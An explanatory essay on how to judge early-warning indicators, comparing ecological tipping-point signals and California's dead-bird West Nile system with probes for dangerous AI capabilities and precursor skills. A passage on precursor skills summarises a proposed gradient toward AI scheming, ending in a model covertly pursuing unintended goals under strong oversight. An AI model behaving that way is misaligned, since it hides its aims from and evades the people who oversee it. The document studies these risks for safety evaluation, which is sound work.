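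| Data | Measurements | Detection rate at 5% false alarms: variance | Detection rate at 5% false alarms: model | False-alarm rate at 90% detection: variance | False-alarm rate at 90% detection: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, variance was no better than an alarm that goes off at random in 5% of cases. The model-based indicator did much better, but these are best-case figures because the test data came from the same models the indicator is based on.

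In the first row, the better indicator depends on the alarm level. The model-based indicator detects more when false alarms have to be rare, but variance gives slightly fewer false alarms when the detection rate has to reach 90%. Boettiger and Hastings objected to fixing the false-alarm rate at 5% out of habit. Following that convention means treating a false alarm as worse than a miss, which is strange when the event is a catastrophe.

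### Studying only the collapses

An ROC curve requires cases in which nothing happened, but ecologists tend to study the lakes and fisheries that collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how this can be misleading. They simulated populations in constant conditions, each with a small chance of falling too low to recover, and examined 266 that died out by chance. Although there was no gradual deterioration to detect, variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise in these populations than in identical ones that survived.

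A population tends to return to its usual size, so to die out by chance it has to suffer a quick run of losses before it can recover. During that run, each count is close to the last, which raises autocorrelation, and the counts move far from their average, which raises variance. An ecologist who examined only the extinct populations would mistake the rise in these indicators for a genuine warning.

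The paper's title refers to a Californian trial in which the prosecution calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower courts convicted a man who matched, but in a city of millions several people might match, and the state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. The error was to confuse the probability of the evidence if the man was innocent with the probability that he was innocent given the evidence. In the earlier example of 200 training runs, someone would make a similar mistake if they saw that an alarm preceded 80% of events and concluded that 80% of alarms are correct, when only 30% are.

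A follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that a large chance swing can produce the same rise in variance even if no collapse follows.

Researchers could easily make the same mistake with AI, although the ecologists do not discuss AI. Suppose researchers take several models that learned to break into company networks and look for tests on which their predecessors' scores had been rising. They will find many, because scores on most tests rise as models improve. Many of the same scores will also have risen in models that never learned to break into a network, and researchers can identify the tests that give false alarms only by including those models.

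### When an alarm is worth acting on

How many false alarms a developer should accept depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability, given everything the developer knows, that the event will come. C_f is the cost of a needless response. C_m is the net loss from not acting when the event comes, which is the harm a response would have prevented minus the cost of the response. Compared with the best choice in hindsight:

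expected loss from acting = (1 − p) × C_f

expected loss from not acting = p × C_m

The developer should act when the second is larger:

p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_f

p > C_f ÷ (C_f + C_m)

Suppose safeguards cost $2 million, including the cost of refusing some legitimate requests, and would prevent $40 million of harm if the capability appeared. C_f is then $2 million and C_m is $38 million, so the developer should act when p is above 2 ÷ 40, or 5%.

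In the 200 training runs, the capability appeared after 8 of the 27 alarms (30%) and in 2 of the 173 runs without an alarm (1%). The developer should therefore add safeguards after every alarm, although most are false, and only after an alarm. The 19 false alarms would cost $38 million and the two misses $76 million, for a total of $114 million. Adding safeguards in every run would waste $380 million, and never adding them would lose the same amount.

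The threshold rises if the response is likely to be late. If the safeguards would arrive in time to prevent only half the harm, C_m falls to $18 million and the threshold doubles to 10%. It also rises if the developer ignores harm to other people. A company that expected to bear only a tenth of the $40 million would put C_m at $2 million and wait until p was above 50%. It would ignore an alarm with a 30% chance of being right, even though the public would be better off if it responded.

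The rule also shows when a poor indicator is useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the more easily triggered version of EWSNet has merit if missing a shift does more harm than intervening needlessly. If its error rates applied to all 286 of their series, the probability of a shift would be 17% after an alarm and 7% without one, compared with a base rate of 15%. It could change a manager's decision only if the manager's threshold for intervening was between 7% and 17%. A manager with a lower threshold should intervene even without an alarm, and one with a higher threshold should ignore the alarms.

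AI developers have seldom published enough to show their own threshold for acting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, so outsiders couldn't tell how likely a harm had to be before the company would act.

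Precise numbers may be impossible for the worst harms. If the safeguards still cost $2 million but the net loss from not acting was $100 billion, the threshold for adding them would be a probability of about 0.002%. No evaluation can show that a probability is that low. A developer who accepted these figures would add the safeguards to any model that might conceivably have the capability, whatever the probe's result.

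### What a clean record proves

Evaluators may be tempted to trust a probe that has never given a false alarm. Suppose its true false-alarm rate is f, and they have tried it in n independent cases where the capability never appeared. The probability of seeing no false alarms is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

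(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so:

f ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 20 negative cases without a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 15%. At that rate, if 5% of cases were positive and the test detected 80% of them, only 22% of alarms would be correct. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, evaluators would need about 300 negative cases without a false alarm.

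In practice they would probably need more, because the formula assumes that the cases are independent. Five versions of one company's model may count for little more than one case, because they share much of their training data and methods. If the first doesn't set off the probe, the other four probably won't either.

The same calculation applies to misses. A probe that gave warning of all ten known events could still miss up to about 26% of future ones. (The shortcut gives 30%, but it is less accurate for small samples.)

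### Safeguards for a capability that may not exist

Developers have sometimes added safeguards without determining whether a model had the dangerous capability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections, which make a model harder to steal and restrict help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not determined that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out because Opus 4 did clearly better on key tests than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold for requiring them.

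By the cost rule, this decision could be sensible even if the model probably lacked the capability. If the model did lack it, the decision would also be a false alarm. Such a false alarm isn't necessarily a mistake, but evaluators still need to identify it to learn how reliable their tests are.

OpenAI's alarm about Astra was easier to settle. The company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and within a month it concluded that Astra had. Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated network or real software under controlled conditions, but they have no equally direct test for biological weapons.

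Trials with novices are the closest substitute. Suppose a developer had decided in advance to count an alarm as false if AI less than doubled a novice's chance of success. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could not have shown whether the alarm was false, because its 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62 times, includes 2. If the threshold had been a tripling, the trial would have been evidence that the alarm was false.

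A different task could have reversed that conclusion. On the virology test used by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI averaged 28%, more than five times the 5% average of those without it. The choice of user also matters, because more proficient novices might have gained more than those in the laboratory trial.

A year without an attack would be poor evidence that the alarm was false, because few people attempt such attacks and the safeguards may have stopped those who tried. A test that the model fails isn't conclusive either, because better scaffolding may later reveal an ability that the first evaluators missed. When the alarm goes off, the developer should therefore state who the user is, what the task is, how much help from the model would count, and when it will decide whether the alarm was false. A verdict of "false" would apply only to the model with the tools available on that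 date.

### Alarms that prevent the harm

A correct alarm can look false when people act on it and prevent the harm. If miners leave when a canary collapses, none of them falls ill, but a gas detector can still confirm that toxic gas was present. A lake manager who cuts angling after a warning has no such check, so if the fish survive, the manager cannot tell whether the cut saved them or they were never in danger.

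Preventing harm can make an alarm's record look much worse than it is. If safeguards prevented the harm after seven of the eight correct alarms in the earlier example, someone who counted only actual harm would conclude that the alarm was right once in 27 times, or 4%. That is below the 5% threshold calculated above, so a developer who trusted this record would stop responding to the alarm, and the harm would return. The opposite mistake is to count every alarm that isn't followed by harm as a success, because then no alarm could ever be counted as false.

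For AI, the best solution is probably to define the event as the capability instead of the harm. Filters on a model's answers may prevent an attack, but they don't remove the ability, which evaluators can test for on a secure copy with the filters off.

This doesn't work if the developer responds by stopping training, because the capability may then never appear. The nearest evidence would come from similar models whose developers kept training, much as an ecologist would compare the managed lake with one where angling continued. The comparison is imperfect because the developer who stopped may have had the more dangerous model.

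### Finding negative cases

A warning system that covers many places, such as the one that used dead birds to predict West Nile virus, routinely collects negative cases, so researchers can measure its precision. AI evaluators have few developers to study and only a handful of leading models each year. Those models also keep improving, so evaluators often can't count a model line that lacks a capability today as a negative case, because it may have that capability next year.

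Burthe and colleagues had a similar problem with warnings near the end of a record, because a turning point might have followed after the data stopped. They excluded every case too close to the start or end of a record to judge. For variance, this removed 69 of 239 cases. Evaluators could do the same by setting a period, such as 12 months, within which the capability has to appear. An alarm from three months ago would not yet count as right or wrong. An alarm from two years ago would count as false if the capability took 18 months to arrive.

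The length of the period should depend on the response. If safeguards take five months to install and cost little to maintain, an alarm that comes 18 months early does little harm, and a 12-month limit would be too strict. If the response is to halt training, an alarm that early could be very expensive.

Older and smaller models are a readily available source of more negative cases, and researchers can create some by training models without a skill that the capability requires. But avoiding false alarms on weak models is easy for a probe. The most useful negative cases are models that do well on most other tests but lack the capability, because they are most likely to cause a false alarm.

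## Dead birds and West Nile virus: one sentinel measured in full

In 2005, California used reports of dead birds to predict where people would fall ill with West Nile virus. Researchers then compared the predictions with the dates and addresses of human cases, which let them measure the validity, lead time and false alarms of a sentinel in real use.

A mosquito picks up the virus from an infected bird and can infect another bird about a week later. As the cycle repeats, more mosquitoes carry the virus, and some of them bite people. Only about a fifth of infected people have symptoms, but in a small minority the virus attacks the nervous system, and close to 10% of those patients die. There is no vaccine or specific treatment for people, so health officials rely on killing mosquitoes and persuading people to avoid bites.

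Crows, jays and magpies often die soon after infection with West Nile virus. Because the virus usually builds up in birds before it spreads to people, a cluster of dead crows should appear before human cases nearby. Inferring human risk from dead crows takes far fewer steps than inferring the quality of a forest from its elk, although birds can also die together for other reasons, such as poisoning.

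### From dead birds to a daily map

Californians reported dead birds through a telephone hotline and a website. A system called DYCAST (Dynamic Continuous-Area Space-Time) turned the reports into maps, as Carney, Ahearn and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warning System for West Nile Virus Risk Areas, California, USA*, describe. It divided the land into cells of 0.44 km² and repeated the same steps for each cell every weekday:

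1. Count the dead birds reported within 2.4 km of the cell's centre over a period of 21 days. If there are fewer than 15, do not test the cell.
2. Count the pairs of birds that died within 0.40 km and three days of each other.
3. Compare that number with the number of close pairs in random simulations. If chance alone would produce so many less than 10% of the time (p < 0.1), mark the cell as high risk.

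Fifteen birds make 105 pairs. By a rough calculation, random scatter would place fewer than one of those pairs that close together, so three close pairs would be enough to mark the cell. Counting pairs as well as birds helps avoid false alarms where the virus is spreading slowly and deaths merely accumulate.

The 2.4 km radius is the distance the mosquitoes typically fly. The 21 days allow one week for the virus to develop in a mosquito and two weeks for two rounds of infection in birds. Brown University quotes Carney as saying that all the parameters are based on experimental data about the virus, mosquitoes and birds. That is true of the range of values the team considered, but the team chose 0.40 km and three days because this pair best matched human cases from 2004. The 2005 season was therefore a fair test on new data, like the visit to new ponds in the mayfly example.

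### The 2005 epidemic

The test covered parts of 17 counties, where the local mosquito-control agencies had chosen to take part. Carney and colleagues counted a cell as correctly predicted if DYCAST had marked it as high risk by the day its first patient fell ill:

| | Human case in the cell | No human case |
|---|---|---|
| **High risk** | 269 | 6,891 |
| **Not high risk** | 64 | 66,543 |

The detection rate was 269 of 333 cells, or 80.8%. The specificity was 90.6%, which means a false-alarm rate of 9.4%.

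DYCAST predicted 289 of 354 cases when counted by patient instead of by cell. The warning came an average of 37.2 days before illness, with a median of 34 days and a range of 0 to 126. There was no limit on how early a warning could come, so one issued four months ahead counted as correct, although it may have had little to do with the later case.

Illness is also a late event to measure from, because people fall ill 2 to 14 days after the mosquito bite. A warning is certain to precede the bite only if it comes at least 15 days before illness. DYCAST's warnings came that early for 71% of the patients, and at least 30 days before illness for 51%. An agency that needed about two weeks to act would have been in time for only about half the cases, even though the average warning came more than five weeks before illness.

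An earlier system in New York City gave less notice in 2001, its first season of real use. In *Dead Bird Clusters as an Early Warning System for West Nile Virus*, Mostashari, Kulldorff and colleagues (2003) report that clusters of dead birds appeared 0 to 40 days (median 12) before people fell ill that year. Some of those people may already have been infected when the cluster appeared.

### Why 96% of the alarms were false

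Only 269 of the 7,160 high-risk cells contained a human case, so DYCAST's precision was 3.8%. Precision was low because the base rate was low, with a case in just 333 of 73,767 cells (0.45%).

The calculation is easiest with odds. The odds of an event are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it. An alarm multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

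likelihood ratio = 80.8% ÷ 9.4% ≈ 8.6

odds before an alarm = 333 ÷ 73,434 ≈ 1 ÷ 221

odds after an alarm = 8.6 ÷ 221 ≈ 0.039

precision = 0.039 ÷ (1 + 0.039) ≈ 3.8%

The AI probe in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 8, slightly lower than DYCAST's, but its precision was about 30% because the dangerous capability appeared in 5% of the training runs. At that base rate, DYCAST's precision would have been 31%.

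Even if DYCAST had detected all 333 cells, its precision would have risen only to 4.6% with the same number of false alarms. To make half its alarms correct at its actual detection rate, it would have had to cut its false-alarm rate from 9.4% to about 0.4%.

### Why the system was still useful

Carney and colleagues considered precision a poor measure of DYCAST, partly because a cell is too small a unit. Mosquitoes fly across several cells, and agencies treat much larger areas. When planes sprayed insecticide over Sacramento that August, they covered 477 km², or more than a thousand cells. To decide whether to spray, officials needed to know whether the virus was spreading across the district, and a high-risk cell could correctly indicate that it was even if the cell contained no patient. Most infections also cause no symptoms, so some of the "false" alarms were probably in cells where people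 had caught the virus without knowing it.

The authors preferred kappa, which measures how far predictions agree with outcomes beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Their version, adapted to data in space and time, stayed between 0.40 and 0.60 for more than four weeks before illness. The ordinary kappa for the table above is only about 0.06, so this favourable result depends heavily on their adaptation.

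A simpler argument is that human cases were concentrated in the high-risk cells. These made up less than 10% of the area, and each was 39 times as likely as another cell to contain a case. But this ratio is too high, as the authors acknowledge, because some of the low-risk cells had no residents. With nobody there to fall ill or report dead crows, those cells count as correct negatives without testing whether dead birds predict human cases. *Assessment of methods for prediction of human West Nile virus (WNV) disease* (Veksler, Eidson and Zurbenko, 2009) compared whole counties in New York State, all of which have residents. People in counties with a strong signal from infected dead birds had only about twice the risk of people elsewhere. Counties are so large that this comparison may hide local differences, so the true ratio for populated areas probably lies between the two figures.

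Under the cost rule given earlier, an alarm with 3.8% precision is worth acting on if a needless response costs less than about a twenty-sixth of the loss from failing to act. Setting a few mosquito traps easily meets that standard. DYCAST showed two clusters in Sacramento County on 23 June. The local agency set traps there on 28 June and caught the county's first infected mosquitoes of the year the next day.

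Spraying a city is more expensive and more controversial, so the agency waited for other evidence, including infected mosquitoes, infected chickens and human cases. It began spraying on 8 August, 46 days after the map showed the two clusters. In *Efficacy of Aerial Spraying of Mosquito Adulticide in Reducing Incidence*, Carney, Husted and colleagues (2008) compared the sprayed areas with the rest of the county. The risk of illness was similar in both before the spraying. Starting two weeks after spraying began, nobody in the sprayed areas fell ill, compared with 18 people in the unsprayed area.

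Spraying was therefore an effective response, and the dead birds had given enough warning to do it earlier. Of the county's 152 patients with known dates and addresses, 103 fell ill before the spraying. Some of those illnesses might have been avoided if the agency had trusted the first alarm, but it had good reason not to, since it could not know in June how reliable the system would be that year.

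### The decline after 2005

California extended DYCAST to the whole state in 2006, and its detection rate collapsed:

| Year | Dead birds reported | Human cases predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 109,358 | 289 of 354 (81.6%) |
| 2006 | 46,365 | 67 of 255 (26.3%) |
| 2007 | 27,611 | 110 of 333 (33.0%) |
| 2008 | 33,594 | 64 of 392 (16.3%) |
| 2009 | 15,472 | 3 of 93 (3.2%) |

DYCAST could not raise an alarm unless people reported at least 15 dead birds within the radius and period, however closely the deaths were clustered. A drop in reporting could therefore disable the system. Carney and colleagues suggest lowering the minimum, but the test is less stable with small numbers.

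The number of reports can't fully explain the fall, because the detection rate halved from 2007 to 2008 even though reports increased. The 2005 figure came from agencies that had volunteered, perhaps because they had more of the virus, while the later figures cover the whole state. Some of the fall may therefore have occurred because the statewide test was harder, not because dead birds became a worse sentinel.

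Mosquito control could also have lowered the rate by preventing cases that DYCAST had predicted. But in 2006, DYCAST predicted 42% of cases in areas where agencies used its maps to guide the killing of mosquito larvae, and 4% where they did not. If prevention were the main cause, we would expect a lower percentage where agencies used the maps. The comparison is weak, because agencies in areas with more of the virus were probably more likely to use them.

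### Three warning systems in Los Angeles

Kwan, Park and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Enzootic Risk Measures for Predicting West Nile Disease, Los Angeles*, compared DYCAST with two alternatives for 2004 to 2010. One was a mosquito index, which multiplies the number of mosquitoes caught per trap each night by the share infected. The other was the average of five scores, each from 1 to 5, for temperature, mosquito numbers, mosquito infections, infected dead birds and infected chickens.

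The study compared the indicators by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that an indicator gives a higher score to a randomly chosen period with human infections than to one without. An indicator no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. The area was 0.982 for the composite, 0.845 for the mosquito index and 0.468 for DYCAST.

The comparison put DYCAST at a disadvantage because the researchers combined its 6,666 cells into one result for the whole district to match the other measures. This discarded its information about where the risk was. Their figures for 2006 are also hard to reconcile. They give DYCAST a specificity of zero, which would mean an alarm in every period without an infection, but they date its first alarm that year to October. The score of 0.468 is good evidence that counts of high-risk cells did not show when people in Los Angeles were at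 risk, but it is weak evidence about how useful the maps were.

The composite has two official thresholds, 2.6 for emergency planning and 4.1 for epidemic conditions. People caught the virus in 41 of the 192 two-week periods:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 40 of 41 (98%) | 28 of 151 (19%) | 40 of 68 (59%) |
| 4.1 | 13 of 41 (32%) | 0 of 151 (0%) | 13 of 13 (100%) |

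At the lower threshold, the composite had a likelihood ratio of 5.3, compared with 8.6 for DYCAST in 2005. But its precision was 59%, compared with DYCAST's 3.8%, because 21% of the periods had an infection and only 0.45% of the cells had a case. Predicting that someone in a district of six million people will catch the virus in a given fortnight is much easier than predicting which few streets they live in.

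The higher threshold never gave a false alarm, but it also never gave a warning. The dates that Kwan and colleagues report produce these lead times, where a negative number means the alarm came after the first human case of the year:

| Year | Lead time at 2.6 | Lead time at 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 52 days | −55 days |
| 2005 | 5 days | −26 days |
| 2006 | −21 days | −52 days |
| 2007 | 5 days | −57 days |
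| 2008 | 9 days | −37 days |
| 2009 | 34 days | No alarm |
| 2010 | 76 days | No alarm |

The paper recommends the lower threshold and reports that it gave at least two weeks' notice in every year except 2008, but its own dates support this for only three of the seven years. The mean lead time was 23 days, but the median was 9, short enough that the first patient may already have been bitten when the alarm came. A late alarm can still be useful in a bad year, because most people fall ill after the first case, but in 2004 there had already been 39 cases by the time the composite reached 4.1.

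The scoring method also penalised early warnings. It counted an alarm as correct only if someone caught the virus in the same two-week period, so an alarm that began seven weeks early would first count as several false ones. Kwan and colleagues say that the 28 false alarms came before human cases began, but the lead times above add up to only about 13 two-week periods, so early warning probably explains around half of them. Because of this scoring rule, the score of 0.982 measures how well the composite identified periods when people were being infected, not how well it predicted them.

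*Evaluation of the effectiveness of the California mosquito-borne virus surveillance*, a later study by Danforth, Snyder and colleagues (2022), avoided this problem by looking at the three weeks after each reading. It used 3,614 human cases from 2009 to 2018. In their model, the rate of human illness rose three- to fourfold with each additional point on the composite, depending on the mosquito species, and the composite predicted illness better than the mosquito index. They caution that the comparison shows only which measure was better, not how accurate either was. They also found that illness fell slightly at the highest readings, perhaps because agencies responded by spraying.

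### Why the chickens reacted late

Many agencies also keep chickens as sentinels. A chicken bitten by an infected mosquito develops antibodies but usually stays healthy, and mosquitoes can't pick up the virus from it. KCLU's *Ventura County's secret weapon against West Nile is chickens* (2026) describes a sentinel flock still kept at a water recycling plant.

*Experimental infection of chickens as candidate sentinels for West Nile virus* (2001) reports that, before the virus reached California, tests of chickens had detected similar viruses there earlier and more cheaply than tests of mosquitoes or wild birds. In Los Angeles, however, the chicken score in the composite stayed at the minimum until people began to fall ill. Chickens, like people, catch the virus when it spreads beyond wild birds, so they aren't infected any earlier. Detection takes longer still because chickens need time to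 develop antibodies and agencies usually test them only every week or two.

Healy, Reisen and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of the Efficiency and Cost of West Nile Virus Surveillance Methods*, measured the delay in three other California districts. Infected dead birds revealed the virus a median of five weeks before the chickens did, and infected mosquitoes two weeks before. The chickens usually reacted last, but at the height of the season, in July and August, they detected the virus in 62% of the weeks in which any method found it, compared with 49% for mosquitoes and 11% for dead birds.

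The order in which sentinels detect the virus can change over time. Foss, Feiszli and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemic versus endemic West Nile virus dead bird surveillance in California*, looked at counties where at least two methods had found the virus. Dead birds were the first to reveal it in 79% of those counties in 2005 but only 32% in 2020, when mosquitoes were first in 55%. An agency still relying on the 2005 ranking in 2020 would have been wrong about which sentinel came first in most of those counties.

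### Hundreds of events and thousands of non-events

None of these studies is about AI, but they used data that AI evaluators usually lack. The 2005 test used 354 human cases with known dates and places, and 73,434 cells without a case. OpenAI's progress from the High to the Critical level in cybersecurity gives only one lead time and no negative cases.

A detection rate is less precise when it is based on fewer events. If a probe gives warning of 8 out of 10 events, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. For DYCAST's 269 out of 333, the range is about 76% to 85%. Both ranges assume that the cases are independent, which was not true of DYCAST. The circle around each cell covered an area of about 41 cells, so neighbouring cells shared most of their dead birds, and all the cells came from one epidemic season.

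AI evaluators could similarly increase their sample size by testing many checkpoints, which are copies of a model that the developer saves during training. This would show precisely when a probe responds in one training run, but it would be much weaker evidence about the next run, just as DYCAST's 81% detection rate in 2005 was a poor guide to 2006.

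## Precursor skills and forecasts of when an ability will appear

A precursor is a skill or internal mechanism of a model without which the target capability can't appear. Dead crows are not a precursor of West Nile disease, because a person can catch the virus where no crow has died. Precursors appeal to AI evaluators, who have few past events to learn from, because the case for watching one rests partly on how the target capability works and not only on a long record of alarms.

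### Necessary and sufficient conditions

In logical terms, a precursor is a necessary condition for the target. A sufficient condition is one that guarantees the target.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of 200 training runs, evaluators test for one necessary condition and one sufficient condition. The necessary condition is the ability to find flaws in unfamiliar code, which they assume every attack on a defended network requires. The sufficient condition is completing an attack on a practice network that they built to be harder to break into than any real one, since a model that can do that can also break into a real network.

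| | Finds flaws in code | Breaks into the practice network |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the capability (10) | 10 | 6 |
| Runs without it (190) | 60 | 0 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 32% | 0% |
| Precision | 14% | 100% |

The 100% detection rate follows from the definition of "necessary". If a model broke into a network without being able to find flaws, the skill would not have been necessary. But the definition doesn't limit false alarms, and this test gives 60 of them.

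The practice network never gives a false alarm, but it misses four models that can break into real networks and fail on this one. It also gives no lead time, because any model that passes already has the capability. A sufficient condition can give early warning only if meeting it guarantees that the capability will appear later.

These guarantees apply to the skill itself, but a test may fail to detect it. If the test of whether a model can find flaws misses the skill in 10% of the models that have it, the detection rate falls to 90%.

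Evaluators can reduce false alarms by waiting to raise the alarm until a model has several necessary skills, but this shortens the warning. Suppose a model acquires three of these skills in months 3, 7 and 11, and the target capability in month 12. An alarm on the first skill gives nine months' warning, while an alarm on all three gives one month. Requiring several skills also makes a missed alarm more likely. If each test independently fails to detect its skill 10% of the time, a model with all three skills passes all three tests 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

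### Canaries from a map of milestones

To use precursors, evaluators have to know what they are. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose asking experts, in three steps:

1. Interview experts to list milestones on the way to some important event in AI.
2. Bring experts together to draw a causal map, with an arrow from each milestone to those that it helps to make possible.
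3. Choose as "canaries" the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or that form a bottleneck.

One proposal is to ask people only about what they know first hand. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of methods they use every day, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines still lack. The organisers then turn these limits into milestones. In a hypothetical case, people who run online political campaigns report that voters leave a conversation when they realise they are talking to a bot. Language experts then map the advances that would make bots more convincing.

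Cremer and Whittlestone also tried part of the method on human-level AI. They took their milestones from interviews with 25 experts but drew the map themselves, and they call it "far from definitive". They identified three candidate canaries from it: representations that separate the different features of an input, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things that can't be observed directly. These are too broad to serve as alarms, because two evaluators could reasonably disagree by years about when AI acquired flexible memory.

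The two kinds of canary also differ in whether they can miss an ability's arrival. An arrow on the map may mean only that progress on one milestone allows progress on another, so a milestone with many arrows may help with many others without being necessary for any of them. A bottleneck that every path to the ability passes through is necessary, so only this kind of canary rules out a miss, in which the ability appears before the milestone is reached.

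Cremer and Whittlestone would set a low bar for calling something a canary, because they think it better to monitor some false positives than to miss a major change. They acknowledge that the method assumes a delay between the canary and what follows, and that progress after a canary could sometimes be very rapid. The map might also help researchers reach the later milestones sooner. They leave future studies to test the method by tracking its predictions.

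### Skills without which the act is impossible

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has a stricter proposal. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) define "precursory capabilities" as "but for" skills, without which a given action is impossible. They took the idea from nuclear safety, where engineers draw event trees to trace how an accident could develop.

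Pistillo and Stix give the example of a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief has to be a competent locksmith, which requires skill with tools, which requires good hand-eye coordination. Even more basically, the thief has to be able to see or feel the vault. Coordination is necessary for many harmless activities, whereas locksmithing is much closer to the crime. Pistillo and Stix therefore arrange precursors along a gradient, from basic skills to those just short of the dangerous act.

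Pistillo and Stix sketch a gradient of precursors to scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. It starts with a model that can reason about itself. Further along, the model can reason that people have power over it, and then that it is less likely to achieve its goals if they discover them. Near the end, it can pursue those goals covertly under strong oversight. Pistillo and Stix want developers to report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as they find it, before they release the model.

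Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, also proposes that developers act on these skills, by replacing the capability thresholds in their safety policies with a standard list of precursors. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), a summary of both papers, says such a list could give a clearer early warning and make it easier for developers to agree on when to act.

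Pistillo raises several objections to the plan. The list of precursors would be incomplete because people understand AI capabilities poorly. Experts might never agree on it, and an international standard usually takes about three years. In response, Pistillo suggests starting with the precursors that experts do agree on, working through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and refining the list later.

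This is a good answer to the objection about speed. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for cybersecurity tasks, it grows about 200-fold in three years. But agreement among experts doesn't show that a skill is necessary. Experts also underestimated novices' ability to learn to grow human cells without a teacher.

### Reaching the target by another route

A model that can't find flaws in code might still break into a network by tricking an employee into revealing a password. Finding flaws would then be necessary for one kind of attack but not for breaking into networks in general. An evaluator who tested only that skill would get no warning before the other kind of attack.

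One response is to test for a more basic skill that every route to the ability requires, such as carrying out a multi-step plan. This makes misses less likely, but nearly every current model has such skills, so the test would raise an alarm for nearly all of them.

Evaluators would do better to test for a precursor on each known route and raise the alarm if a model has any of them. Suppose that 32% of the models without the target capability can find flaws in code and 20% can deceive an employee. An alarm on either skill would go off for between 32% and 52% of these models, depending on how many have both. Evaluators accept more false alarms in order to cover both routes.

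Tests for precursor skills can still miss a route to the target capability that nobody has thought of. The best check is to train models that lack every precursor on the list and see whether the capability appears anyway. If it appears even once, the list is incomplete. If it doesn't appear in repeated attempts, an unknown route is less likely, at least for models of that kind.

### An internal precursor of copying

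*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested a precursor for in-context copying, a simple, harmless ability. If a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later has "Ms" again, a model with this ability predicts "Okafor", even if the name never appeared in its training data.

Researchers understand how transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, learn to copy from earlier text. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses components called attention heads to draw information from earlier tokens. Copying normally takes two of these heads. A previous-token head records, at each position, which token came just before. An induction head uses these records to find where the current token appeared earlier, and copies the token that followed it. The previous-token head is therefore the precursor.

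Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which sequences of tokens recurred. The models had the same settings and different random starting points. At regular intervals, Howe measured how strongly heads in the first layer attended to the previous token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.10 counted as the alarm. The event to be forecast was an advantage in predicting repeated tokens that was large enough, at two checks in a row, to make the right token roughly seven times as probable.

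In the first version of the experiment, a model could copy by position, without an induction head. Howe noticed this in a trial run and varied the distance between repeats so that the shortcut no longer worked.

For comparison, Howe also used an alarm that went off when the model's loss on its training text fell below a threshold. Howe chose that threshold in hindsight to give the best possible result.

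| | Previous-token head | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the event | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Median lead time | 975 steps | 50 steps |
| Shortest lead time | 825 steps | −25 steps |

A step is one update of the model's weights. The rank correlation would be 1 if the runs had their alarms in exactly the same order as they acquired the ability. The two alarms are equally good by this measure, but the loss alarm usually went off when copying was already appearing. Rank correlation doesn't measure how far in advance an alarm goes off. Howe had planned to compare the alarms by rank correlation alone, but concluded that researchers should always report lead time with it.

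Copying appeared at similar times in all 30 runs, between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing the midpoint would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and copying appeared within it in all of the other 15. That is clearly better than guessing, although the true success rate could still be as low as 82%.

Behaviour alone would have been a poor predictor of when the ability would appear. The models got slightly better at copying before the sudden improvement, but the timing of this early gain was almost uncorrelated with when the ability appeared (−0.03).

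### Runs in which the ability could not form

To measure false alarms, Howe built 15 negative cases. Ten were models trained on the same language without any repetition, so they had no examples of copying to learn from. The other five had only one layer, which is too few for the two heads to work in sequence. None of the 15 learned to copy, and none triggered the alarm.

Howe had wrongly expected the previous-token head to form in the ten runs without repetition. Each token in this language depended only on the one before it, so a model could predict the next token from the current token alone and had no use for a previous-token head.

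Howe therefore designed a harder test, using a second language in which the next token also depended on the one before the current token. In this language, a previous-token head was useful whether or not the model learned to copy. Howe trained ten models on it under conditions that blocked copying, and the precursor gave a false alarm in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400. Raccoons that thrive on campsite garbage are similarly misleading as an indicator species, because their success doesn't depend on the condition being monitored.

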